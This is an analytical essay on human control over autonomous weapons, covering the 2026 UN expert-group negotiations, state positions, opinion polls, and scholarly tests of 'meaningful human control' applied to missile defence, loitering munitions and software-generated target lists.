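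Russia opposes any new legal obligation. It has told the UN that existing law is sufficient and that states should decide for themselves on the "specific forms and methods" of human control. It also maintains that autonomous weapons are future weapons, so the discussion should exclude existing systems, yet its experts cite experience with existing systems as evidence of autonomy's benefits. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if existing systems are relevant evidence of the benefits, they are also relevant evidence of the human role.

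Russia's formula and the American one have much the same effect, since both let each government judge whether its own arrangements are good enough. In September 2026, diplomats from the two countries together got a UN draft to drop its requirement that a person check targets selected by AI, according to the Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. A state could oppose that requirement because it would rule out the Phalanx missile-defence system, which nobody could use properly if a person had to check every missile. But diplomats worried only about missile defence could have asked for an exception.

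Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and other states want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, argued that decisions about who lives and who dies must remain with people. His objection was moral, so greater accuracy would not resolve it. Austria gives up less by taking this position than the United States or China would, because it is not a major developer of these weapons. Its stance still counts against the idea that all states share the norm of reduced human control. If Austria considers a human decision about each life essential, it is unlikely to accept human oversight that leaves no time for that decision.

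### The Pentagon and its AI suppliers

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the American AI company Anthropic fell out over several issues, including the use of the company's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum that Trump signed in June would give the government the advantage in such disputes. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent them from using an AI system, disable it, or substantially change it without their approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes these to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

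Some of this makes military sense, because no army wants its supplier to be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. The order shows that the administration wants the law and its own policies to be the only limits. Since the law does not specify how much human judgment an attack requires, and the directive leaves the amount flexible, the government would keep nearly all the discretion. The order does not show that the Pentagon intends to use weapons without human supervision. A government might refuse a supplier's restriction on such use purely because it thinks elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights.

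A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered decision-support systems, even where humans play only a small role. The American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited by RTVI. As long as an officer approved each strike, even after only a brief look, no weapon had selected its own target.

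### What the public and the military think

In most polls, a majority of people oppose autonomous weapons. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos described these as systems that, unlike current drones, select and attack targets without human intervention. About three in five people opposed their use and one in five supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, but the wording was reasonably neutral.

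Public support for autonomous weapons rises when the survey question gives a reason to want them. Horowitz tested this in two survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016 as *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American forces. These are two of the reasons governments give, and they seem to persuade the public as well.

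The political scientists Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka ran a survey experiment with a large American sample for *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024). Support for autonomous weapons also depended significantly on whether respondents believed that these made more or fewer mistakes than weapons with a human operator. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more likely to object. This does not fit well with the Ipsos poll, where the moral objection was popular. Perhaps people readily agree with a moral statement on a list, but give it less weight once they can compare error rates.

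Surveys of the military are harder to interpret. When the political scientist Charli Carpenter polled 1,000 Americans in 2013, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, and opposition was even higher among active-duty respondents. But active-duty personnel make up only about half a per cent of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include around five, not all of them officers. The experiments with cadets measured how readily they follow a machine's advice. An officer can follow advice she thinks she has too little time to check, so her behaviour does not show whether she considers the arrangement appropriate.

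The polls support one part of the alleged norm, that a person should take part in the decision to attack. They do not test the other part, that a small role is enough, because their questions covered only weapons with no human involvement or compared such weapons with ones that a person operates. A better survey would describe an officer who approves every attack, and vary whether she has ten seconds or ten minutes to decide, whether she can see the evidence behind the proposal, and whether the target is a missile or a person. Judging by Horowitz's results, many people would probably accept ten seconds when a ship is under attack. It would be much more informative to know whether they, and the officers who do this work, would also accept ten seconds when the target is a person on a target list.

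## How the smaller role has been handled in UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and since 2017 through its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group works by consensus, so any state can block proposed wording. Its records are useful for studying the norm Bode describes, because delegates have to tell their rivals how large a role they think people should keep.

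Bode argued in 2023 that the debate treats autonomous weapons as a future problem, although weapons in service have already shaped how states think about human control. She found that delegates ignore those weapons, set them apart from the debate, or cite them as good examples of human control.

### Weapons already in service

The GGE held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On one afternoon, none of the first 24 states to speak about human control named a weapon in service, according to the unofficial automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They had a practical reason not to, since they were editing four paragraphs of a draft and naming a weapon invites its owner to defend it. Their silence therefore doesn't show that they approved of how crews operate such weapons.

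Delegates can treat existing weapons as a separate matter by describing their task as prevention. The GGE's full title refers to "emerging technologies". In September 2026 Russia told a committee preparing the CCW's review conference that it saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Such language suits weapons that nobody has used yet. Panama's delegate agreed that the talks had begun as a preventive measure, but said militaries were now using these weapons.

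The clearest praise for existing weapons is still in the American papers that presented the Phalanx and Aegis as models. Singapore used air defence to object to Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It said threats to an air defence system arrive within seconds, so a human would probably be unable to intervene meaningfully. Bode criticises air defences for the same reason, but Singapore used it to argue for weakening the text. Singapore called its example hypothetical, although navies have had such weapons since the 1970s.

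Singapore's statement is the best evidence in the 2026 records that the limits of existing weapons influence what states are willing to put in writing. But Singapore argued from necessity and only about fast threats, and it did not claim that a few seconds would be enough when the target is a person.

Other speakers drew the opposite lesson from current practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the draft's measures of control already reflected how militaries use weapons, "including existing autonomous weapons", and that states should therefore not treat these measures as optional. Norway warned that handing more tasks to machines could diminish the human role. Both statements are counterexamples to Bode's three responses, but they are general, and nobody that afternoon asked what the operator of a particular weapon can see or how long she has to decide.

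### From "meaningful" control to indirect control

Bode traces the public commitment to human control to the eleven Guiding Principles the CCW's members adopted in 2019. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. People and machines may work together in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as the result complies with the law.

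In February 2023 the United States launched its political declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, including decision support, and places them within a responsible human chain of command and control. A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a non-binding blueprint that calls for appropriate human involvement. All these texts require a person somewhere in the organisation that uses the weapon, but a military could follow them all and still give its operator ten seconds to decide and no independent information.

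The GGE's drafts were more detailed. From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as delegates commented. In 2025 he asked whether people must always exercise control while a weapon selects and attacks its targets, or can sometimes do so indirectly, before the weapon selects any (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The December 2025 version of the *Rolling Text* from the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

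By September 2026, most delegates who addressed the chair's question, including supporters of strict rules, accepted that control could be indirect. Pakistan, which in 2013 was the first state to call for a ban, backed wording under which control need not be constant or direct. The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack.

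Sri Lanka was the main exception. Its delegate called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" and opposed "normalizing the absence of effective control". Bangladesh and Nigeria could accept indirect control only if it did not become nominal or merely procedural. Belgium reminded the others that even "human judgment and control" was a compromise for the many delegations, including its own, that had first asked for meaningful human control.

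### The ability to act on a judgement

During the September session, In den Bosch suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Pakistan objected that a reader might take the new phrase to mean that only the judgement had to be human and that a machine could control itself.

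Greece, Canada, Norway and Bulgaria preferred the old order but said they could accept the new one, some with conditions. China also preferred the old phrase and called human control a core element. But it objected to listing limits on the scale, duration and area of an attack, which are among the most practical ways to exercise that control.

Delegates disagreed more about what control would require. The table compares how four proposals would apply if a loitering munition lost its radio link while searching a street for an enemy vehicle, and children then came out of a school. Its last column considers only the proposed wording, but the attacker would still have to obey the ordinary rules on precautions.

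| Proposal | What people would have to do | Is control sufficient in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, as amended by Norway | Make the necessary legal judgements and stay able to act on them, including when circumstances change | No, if the law requires a new judgement and nobody can act on it |
| The chair | Determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law | Yes, if the determination before launch was sound |
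| Israel | Exercise control directly or indirectly, so that the weapon's use complies with the law | Yes, if the attack is lawful |
| United States | Give effect to their judgements, if necessary through measures taken before the attack, and intervene where feasible | Yes, if nobody could feasibly have intervened |

Pakistan pointed out that a state could meet the requirement in the chair's proposal by deciding in good faith, before an attack, that the attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway similarly noted that the duty to take constant care of civilians can require a new assessment when circumstances change.

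Finland raised the strongest objection to the Irish proposal: every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, so requiring that people be able to intervene throughout would also exclude ordinary missiles. Norway had partly answered this earlier that afternoon, when it responded to a similar concern from Singapore. It said that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to act on a judgement at the moment when the law required them to make it. This answers most of Finland's objection, but leaves open how much time must pass between launch and impact before the law requires a new judgement.

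The United States said three measures were always necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. But it said the extent of the assessment depends on "how much time you have to conduct the assessment". This comes close to publicly justifying the small human role. The time condition is as flexible as the word "appropriate" in the US directive, because a military can leave itself too little time for a longer assessment by buying a faster weapon or launching more of them.

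Delegates also disagreed about whether to limit the number of attacks a weapon could make before a person had to authorise it again. In den Bosch had removed this limit. Norway and Nigeria wanted to restore it, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Such a limit would help with the problem of drone swarms, because an operator could not authorise twenty attacks with one approval.

### What the September 2026 report requires

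The GGE adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In den Bosch later told the United Nations preparatory committee that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

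The report contains less than the drafts did. The ICRC (2026) had welcomed a requirement in the July draft that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not accept such terms, but he kept the paragraph, with added clarifications, because it mattered to many others. The final version omits these terms, as well as references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons (Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)). Human Rights Watch blames several states, including Russia and the United States, for the weaker text.

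Of these cuts, leaving out design probably matters most for the human role, because an officer who has to judge an attack's expected effects depends on choices that, as Bode told Ruigrok, designers have often already made.

The report also does not specify how much control is required. Even the fuller draft set no thresholds, as the ICRC pointed out. For example, it did not specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye, whose company STM makes the Kargu-2 drone, stated before the adoption that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

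Defensive weapons apparently get no general exemption. Before the report's adoption, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that its description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The description excludes a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, but includes one that finds and selects targets itself when people have specified only a class of targets.

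A Phalanx in automatic mode fires at whatever meets its criteria for a threat, so it seems to fall within the description. Israel had welcomed a change to a draft that added the words "with lethal force" (United Nations), and the gun's owners might argue that it isn't covered because shooting down a missile isn't lethal. If the Phalanx is covered, delegates who accept the report can no longer treat autonomous weapons as purely a future problem. But a navy could probably keep using the gun as it does now, because the report sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene.

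A separate rule for weapons that shoot at missiles might have allowed delegates to demand more control over weapons that attack people. Under a single general rule, any state can object that a demand suitable for a drone over a city is impossible for a ship's gun to meet. The description in this text presumably also leaves out decision support systems such as Lavender, which provide some of the strongest reported evidence of token human control.

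### The General Assembly vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to an ICRC statement reported by the Turkish outlet Anews, 163 states backed the resolution's call to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, 156 states had voted in the committee for a more cautious text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The UN General Assembly's version of that text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), referred to work in the GGE "with a view to future negotiations".

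The number of supporters therefore grew slightly even as the request became stronger. But the resolution did not settle whether an instrument would be binding, and a state can support negotiations without wanting a strict result. The ICRC's figure also omits votes against and abstentions, which matter a great deal when the objectors may be the main military powers.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty during the conference. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that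 Russia also dragged out the talks.

Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, told reporters that the conference settled on "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The GGE will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. It may recommend a binding protocol to the CCW, but Anews notes that this is not guaranteed.

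Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although it fell short of the binding treaty that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. The new mandate goes somewhat further, because the group has to produce an instrument, but any state can still block a demanding standard of human control.

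### A lower standard or a disputed one

Practice may have lowered the standard that states are willing to write down, and the wording partly supports this reading. Many delegations first asked for *meaningful* human control. In later drafts this became human judgement and control suited to the context, and in the final report it became control and human judgement. Singapore openly used the limits of air defence to argue against a stricter rule.

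But a consensus text can go only as far as the most reluctant state will accept, and other states may agree to it without thinking it right. Switzerland and Austria told the GGE that the revised draft was less ambitious than they had wanted. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Bargaining explains much of the retreat, without assuming that most states changed their beliefs. Israel and the United States also based much of their case on existing law, so it is hard to tell how much their use of automated weapons affected their position.

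Ukraine's position is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that practice changes beliefs. Its forces use drones that finish an attack after losing their link to the pilot, so it has an obvious reason to want loose wording. Yet its delegate supported the chair's requirement that people determine that an attack will comply with the law, and opposed removing the explanation of control because some actors could exploit the omission. According to LB.ua, Ukraine also supported a binding protocol or was willing to accept one.

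States can support binding rules without supporting a large human role, so the rapid growth in support for such rules does not by itself show that states reject the low standard. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's members, supported moving to negotiations. But the rolling text allowed for control that depends on context, and several of the stricter delegations accepted that people need not control a weapon constantly. A treaty based on that text could be binding and still permit a human role as small as a sailor's brief veto.

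The records therefore support a narrower version of Bode's claim. Many states publicly accept that people can exercise much of their control before an attack, and hardly any have asked navies to give up automatic guns. But they have not accepted weapons that nobody can restrain when circumstances change, which is why Ireland's proposal was so contentious. A majority vote on that proposal, with missile defence excluded, would show much more about what states consider appropriate than a text that any one of them could block.

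## Whether current practice passes tests of meaningful human control

The UN experts' report of September 2026 requires control and human judgement without specifying how much. Scholars and humanitarian organisations have proposed more definite tests. These tests matter for Bode's claim because a small human role may still be sufficient. If weapons in service passed them, a norm that accepts those weapons would be fairly harmless.

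### Four tests

Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff developed the idea of "meaningful human control" in a 2016 paper. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that recur in definitions of the phrase:

- Operators have enough training and experience, and the weapon gives them clear and reliable information.
- They can change its settings, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target, and they have time to understand the situation first.
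- Designers have built and tested the weapon well enough for it to behave predictably.
- An accountability framework covers the weapon from design to retirement.

If all four are necessary, good testing cannot make up for a lack of time.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to morally important changes around them.

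Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines setting a thermostat on a day when a colleague with a medical condition is due to visit. The thermostat cannot detect that a cold room would make the colleague ill, but it is still under Wood's control, and if he forgets to turn up the heating, the fault is his. That seems right as long as he can change the setting at any time. But Wood says the same of a thermostat that he can adjust only early in the morning, which leaves him unable to change the temperature when his colleague arrives. The main disagreement about weapons that nobody can call off after launch is whether this still counts as control.

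Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the control required depends on the weapon and the setting. They want people to keep three roles: preventing harm when the weapon goes wrong, being answerable under criminal law, and making the moral decision to take a life. To turn these roles into rules, they ask what the weapon attacks and why, where it operates, and how it works, and then assign one of the five levels of control on the scale that Bode and Watts also use.

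By default, a person must select the target or choose among targets that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions. A human veto might be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as missiles. Approving the software's selection might be enough if planners have already chosen the target, or if the weapon attacks people in a place without civilians, such as the high seas. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is a reason for stricter control. A weapon that needs no human involvement after launch fails the test, unless its time and area are so tightly limited that a person has still clearly chosen the targets.

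In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which they may be used, and requiring supervision by someone who can intervene in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would be stricter in doubtful cases, because they would forbid anything states had not agreed to allow, while the ICRC's would allow anything not prohibited, within its limits.

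### Three cases

The table applies these tests to three cases. The first is a ship's automatic gun. A commander switches it on in open sea when a missile attack is likely, and a sailor can stop it. The second is a munition that searches a wide area for hours and attacks whatever fits its target profile, without anyone approving the strike. In the third, officers spend seconds approving each person as a target from a list that software has produced, as Israeli intelligence officers reportedly did in Gaza.

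| Test | Missile defence at sea | Loitering munition | Rapidly approved list of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four elements | Doubtful, because the sailor has only seconds to stop a shot | Fails, because nobody can assess the target or stop the attack | Fails, because officers lack time and information |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes in empty waters if the commander understands the gun | Fails tracking if civilians can arrive unnoticed; may pass tracing | Fails tracking, because officers would miss reasons to spare someone; tracing is doubtful |
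| Graded approach | Passes, if states agree on the exception | Fails | Fails where civilians are present |
| ICRC limits | Probably passes | Fails on time and area, and banned outright if it targets people | Not covered, because a person formally selects each target |

Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves discuss the Phalanx gun and the Harpy munition. The other verdicts are less certain, partly because none of the tests specifies a time in seconds or an area in square kilometres.

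The loitering munition does worst. The Harpy targets radars, which are easy to recognise, but Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy can move a radar next to a school or hospital while the munition is in the air. A version with a live camera and an operator who approves each strike would do much better on the four elements. It would still need an exception under the graded approach if software had selected the target.

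The tests give different results for the ship's gun because some require that a person be able to stop each shot and others don't. Wood objects that any requirement for direct control over individual attacks would outlaw missile defences that navies have used for decades. He adds that an "attack" in law can mean a larger operation rather than a single strike. The gun passes under the graded approach because it shoots at objects in a fairly predictable setting, so little depends on the sailor's veto.

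This verdict is more favourable to air defences than Bode and Watts's, but it does not extend to the accidents they studied. The Patriot batteries that hit two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also defending against missiles, but in airspace that friendly pilots were using. Those batteries would have passed a test that considers only what a weapon is meant to hit, so a test must give the setting at least as much weight as the intended target.

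The list of people shows a gap in the ICRC's proposal. The proposal would ban a drone that selected a person and attacked without approval, but not a strike on the same person if software selected them and an officer approved it after 20 seconds. The ordinary rules on distinction and precautions would still apply to that strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini also wrote about weapons, but we can apply their scale to the list because it measures what the human operator does. An officer who only approves a name is at the middle level, which they would not accept in a city full of civilians.

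Under the tracing condition, a commander who approved the list knowing that one name in ten was wrong would be easy to identify and blame, but he may not have had the "proper moral understanding" that the condition requires. If knowing about the risk is enough, a callous decision satisfies the condition, but if the understanding has to be morally sound, the condition measures how good the decision was as well as who controlled it.

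### Control before launch

Some writers think people can have enough control even if they take no part in an attack once it has begun. Wood makes this argument in the most detail. He distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. The terms come from Sean Welsh, another writer on autonomous weapons. In Wood's view, control is meaningful if competent people set the policy and can reasonably foresee its results.

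Commanders can limit a weapon's attacks by choosing where and when to use it. Its range and operating time also impose limits. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that switches itself off after an hour cannot attack the next day. Commanders can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, raise the level of confidence it needs, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike.

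Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood compares a commander whose weapon still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade, though not all of its effects.

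This defence works well for the ship's gun but poorly for the loitering munition in the table. Wood himself writes that responsible use will require narrow limits on area and time. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and assumes that the people using the weapon are trying to obey the law. He does not defend the rapidly approved list either, and largely agrees with Bode about it. He argues that an officer who defers to software has handed over her will to it, even if she formally makes every decision.

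In *Meaningful Human Command*, an earlier chapter with the same main title as Hepworth and colleagues' paper, Devitt (2023) starts from the problem that people cannot follow a cyber weapon that acts in milliseconds and lose concentration when an underwater drone does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients decide what doctors should do if they can no longer choose for themselves. Commanders would write the directive after working through simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones.

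This would give people time to think, which they often lack at the moment of attack. But unlike a patient's directive, which concerns the patient's own body, a commander's directive would mostly affect people who had no say in it. Devitt does not specify what a directive must contain or forbid, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

Hepworth and colleagues base their version of "meaningful human command" on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. They illustrate it with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through,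 so the vehicle takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives afterwards.

Most people would be glad that it did, but if the vehicle had been a weapon and the 5 per cent a limit on where it could search for targets, the software would have overridden the commander's limit when she could not object. Wood's argument depends on limits that hold when the link fails. A commander has much less control if software may reinterpret her intent, so the two proposals should not be treated as the same defence.

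### Objections to relying on prior limits

#### Changing circumstances

A commander's assessment of an area may be correct at launch but out of date by the time of the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch proposal to treat control at the planning stage as sufficient. They think it may work for targets that planners have already located, but not for targets that turn up during the operation. The state would still have a duty of care to civilians, but its forces would no longer be able to act on it.

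Wood replies that circumstances can change even between the firing of a bullet and its impact. But a bullet is in the air for a second or two, and a munition may be there for hours. Suppose that civilian vehicles resembling the target arrive at random, at an average rate r per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one arrives during the search is:

P = 1 − e^(−r × A × t)

Here A is the area in square kilometres and t is the time in hours. If r is 0.01, a 15-minute search of 2 square kilometres has a 0.5 per cent chance of meeting such a vehicle. For a six-hour search of 100 square kilometres, the chance is 99.8 per cent. Limiting only the time to 15 minutes would reduce it to 22 per cent, and limiting only the area to 2 square kilometres would reduce it to 11 per cent. The rate is invented, and the weapon might not attack every such vehicle. Still, the calculation supports the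 ICRC's approach of limiting both, and it shows why a weapon that is acceptable for a few minutes over a small area may not be for an afternoon over a large one.

Some limits set in advance are also too weak, even when the user has chosen the exact place. A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine decides where it goes and what will set it off, yet many states have banned such mines. Wood's comparison with anti-tank mines does not cover this case, because a footstep is not supposed to set off an anti-tank mine.

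#### Opaque systems

Limits set in advance work only if the commander knows what the weapon is likely to mistake for a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person would rarely make such mistakes, so a commander may not think to guard against them. This problem would remain even if the machine were more accurate on average.

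Wood replies that unpredictability may make a weapon unlawful to use but does not mean that its user lacks control. He compares such a weapon to a fragmentation bomb, whose user cannot predict where each fragment will go. But the bomb's user knows roughly how far the fragments fly, while unexplained classification errors have no comparable known limit unless testers have found out when they occur.

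Requiring several sensors to agree helps if they make different mistakes. If two sensors each independently mistake 5 per cent of bulldozers for tanks, both will be wrong about only 0.25 per cent of them. But bulldozers are loud and heavy, so a microphone and a ground-vibration sensor would probably be wrong about the same ones, and a camera would be a better second check.

#### Responsibility

Hepworth and colleagues maintain that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decide to build and deploy every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini focus on the narrower question of criminal liability. A war crimes conviction generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. After an unexpected error, the commander can plead, perhaps truthfully, that she could not have foreseen it, the programmer that he could not anticipate every battlefield, and the official who reviewed the weapon that her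 role was limited.

A chain of human decisions therefore does not guarantee that anyone is criminally responsible. Criminal responsibility can also be absent when an ordinary missile malfunctions, so the objection does not rule out every autonomous weapon. It is strongest against weapons whose errors are both serious and hard to foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject no-fault state compensation for victims as a solution, because compensation is not a substitute for punishing a crime.

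Some critics would object even if responsibility were clear. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when a machine selects its target, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die, and that this is disrespectful even to an enemy soldier. In Wood's view, the machine only carries out the will of the person who deployed it. Someone who orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in a small area has arguably decided about their crews, but this is harder to say of someone who launches a search without knowing whom it will find.

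### The circularity problem

Bode writes that patterns of use "define the substance of the human control norm". This could be true as a description of what states accept, but usual practice cannot also be the test of whether the control they accept is enough. If "meaningful" meant whatever is usual, no weapon in common use could fail the test. Suppose most armies give an officer ten seconds to review a target. Ten seconds would then be sufficient by definition. If they all cut the time to five seconds next year, a system that allows only five would go from failing to passing, although its operators would know no more than before.

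Bode avoids this circular reasoning, because she calls operators' control "compromised" even though it is normal. She must therefore be judging it by a standard from outside the practice. Critics can dispute that standard, which comes mainly from her definition of human agency and from research on how people work with machines.

Governments that present existing weapons as models of good control are more exposed to the problem, and so, to some extent, are critics of strict tests. Wood criticises a test because it would forbid long-established missile defences, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want to avoid banning weapons whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. Such arguments are defensible if there is a separate reason to think the weapons acceptable. There is such a reason for a gun at sea, which fires at missiles where few civilians are likely to be. That reason would not apply to a munition used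 over a town, even if many armies had bought it.

Militaries can also judge a weapon by a standard other than how it is already used. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched for targets by itself within an area that the user had set. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this version was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser. This increase in human control is a clear counterexample to the idea that practice always lowers the standard.

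The missile failed because the rules of engagement did not change to suit it. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of the US directive on autonomous weapons. They think its restrictions would go a long way towards meaningful control, but senior officials can override them. A weapon that fails an American review today could also pass later simply because the policy had changed. This is a practical concern because President Trump has ordered a yearly review of the directive.

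### Two ways the law could change

According to Bode, military practice that departs from the established understanding of the law can change what counts as lawful if enough states and legal specialists come to accept it. If no agreement emerges, the written law stays the same, but governments understand it differently and it restrains them less.

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target can illustrate both. Suppose an army approves each target in 20 seconds. In the first scenario, military manuals and courts begin to treat the checks that fit into 20 seconds as all that is feasible. A commander who did only those checks would be obeying the law as everyone then understood it. In the second scenario, the manuals still call for thorough verification, and some governments insist on it, but others say that 20 seconds is thorough enough. People would disagree about whether the same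 commander had broken the law, and the commander would be unlikely to face trial.

The first outcome would be harder to reverse, but people could see it and object. Bode is more concerned about the second, in which states keep the language of restraint but no longer agree on what it requires. She concedes that a requirement for human control is in the spirit of the law more than its letter. There is therefore no clear rule on human control that could lose its meaning, and the damage would be to the rules on verification and civilian harm.

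The political scientist Ian Hurd would question whether either scenario is new. He argues that no objective line separates lawful from unlawful force, and that looking for a shared core of legal understanding is futile. On that view, governments have always used the law's vagueness to justify what they wanted to do. Bode replies that states do share many understandings of the law, and that researchers can trace how these change. Her reply is convincing only where researchers can establish what the earlier understanding was, and states may never have shared one about how long an officer should spend on a target.

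So far the second scenario fits the record somewhat better. No new legal reading of human control has won general agreement, and Türkiye denied that the September 2026 report established one. The two scenarios could also happen in sequence. If the Geneva talks of 2027 and 2028 produced a treaty with a low standard, states would be writing current practice into law.

### Proposals for raising the standard

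In her 2025 policy brief, Bode argues that policymakers should choose the standard of control openly instead of letting it develop unnoticed, and she makes four proposals.

The most useful step is to specify what each person in the process is there to do. Bode lists several possible goals: keeping someone accountable, correcting the system's mistakes, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. These can conflict. A sailor with four seconds to decide may be able to stop the system in an emergency but cannot also correct subtle errors, and if she is there mainly to be accountable, she may take the blame for something she could not prevent. Once a military has named the goal, outsiders can ask for evidence that it is being met. For error correction, the evidence would be the share of deliberately planted mistakes that crews catch. For accountability,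 an investigator should be able to establish who knew what. Dignity is the hardest to check, because no measurement can show whether someone took a death seriously.

She also wants militaries to map how working with a machine helps or hinders human agency, and then decide what balance is acceptable for each use and level of risk. The mapping would produce information that is barely available to the public now. A government could still map the limits of a ten-second review and declare them acceptable, so mapping alone would not raise the standard. But the government would have to make that decision knowingly, and if it published its reasons, researchers would have the kind of justification that the evidence for Bode's norm lacks.

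She also proposes using what researchers in other safety-critical fields have learned about people and machines, which could improve displays and training fairly quickly. The US Navy's changes to the Aegis displays after the Iran Air disaster suggest that militaries will make such improvements after a serious enough failure.

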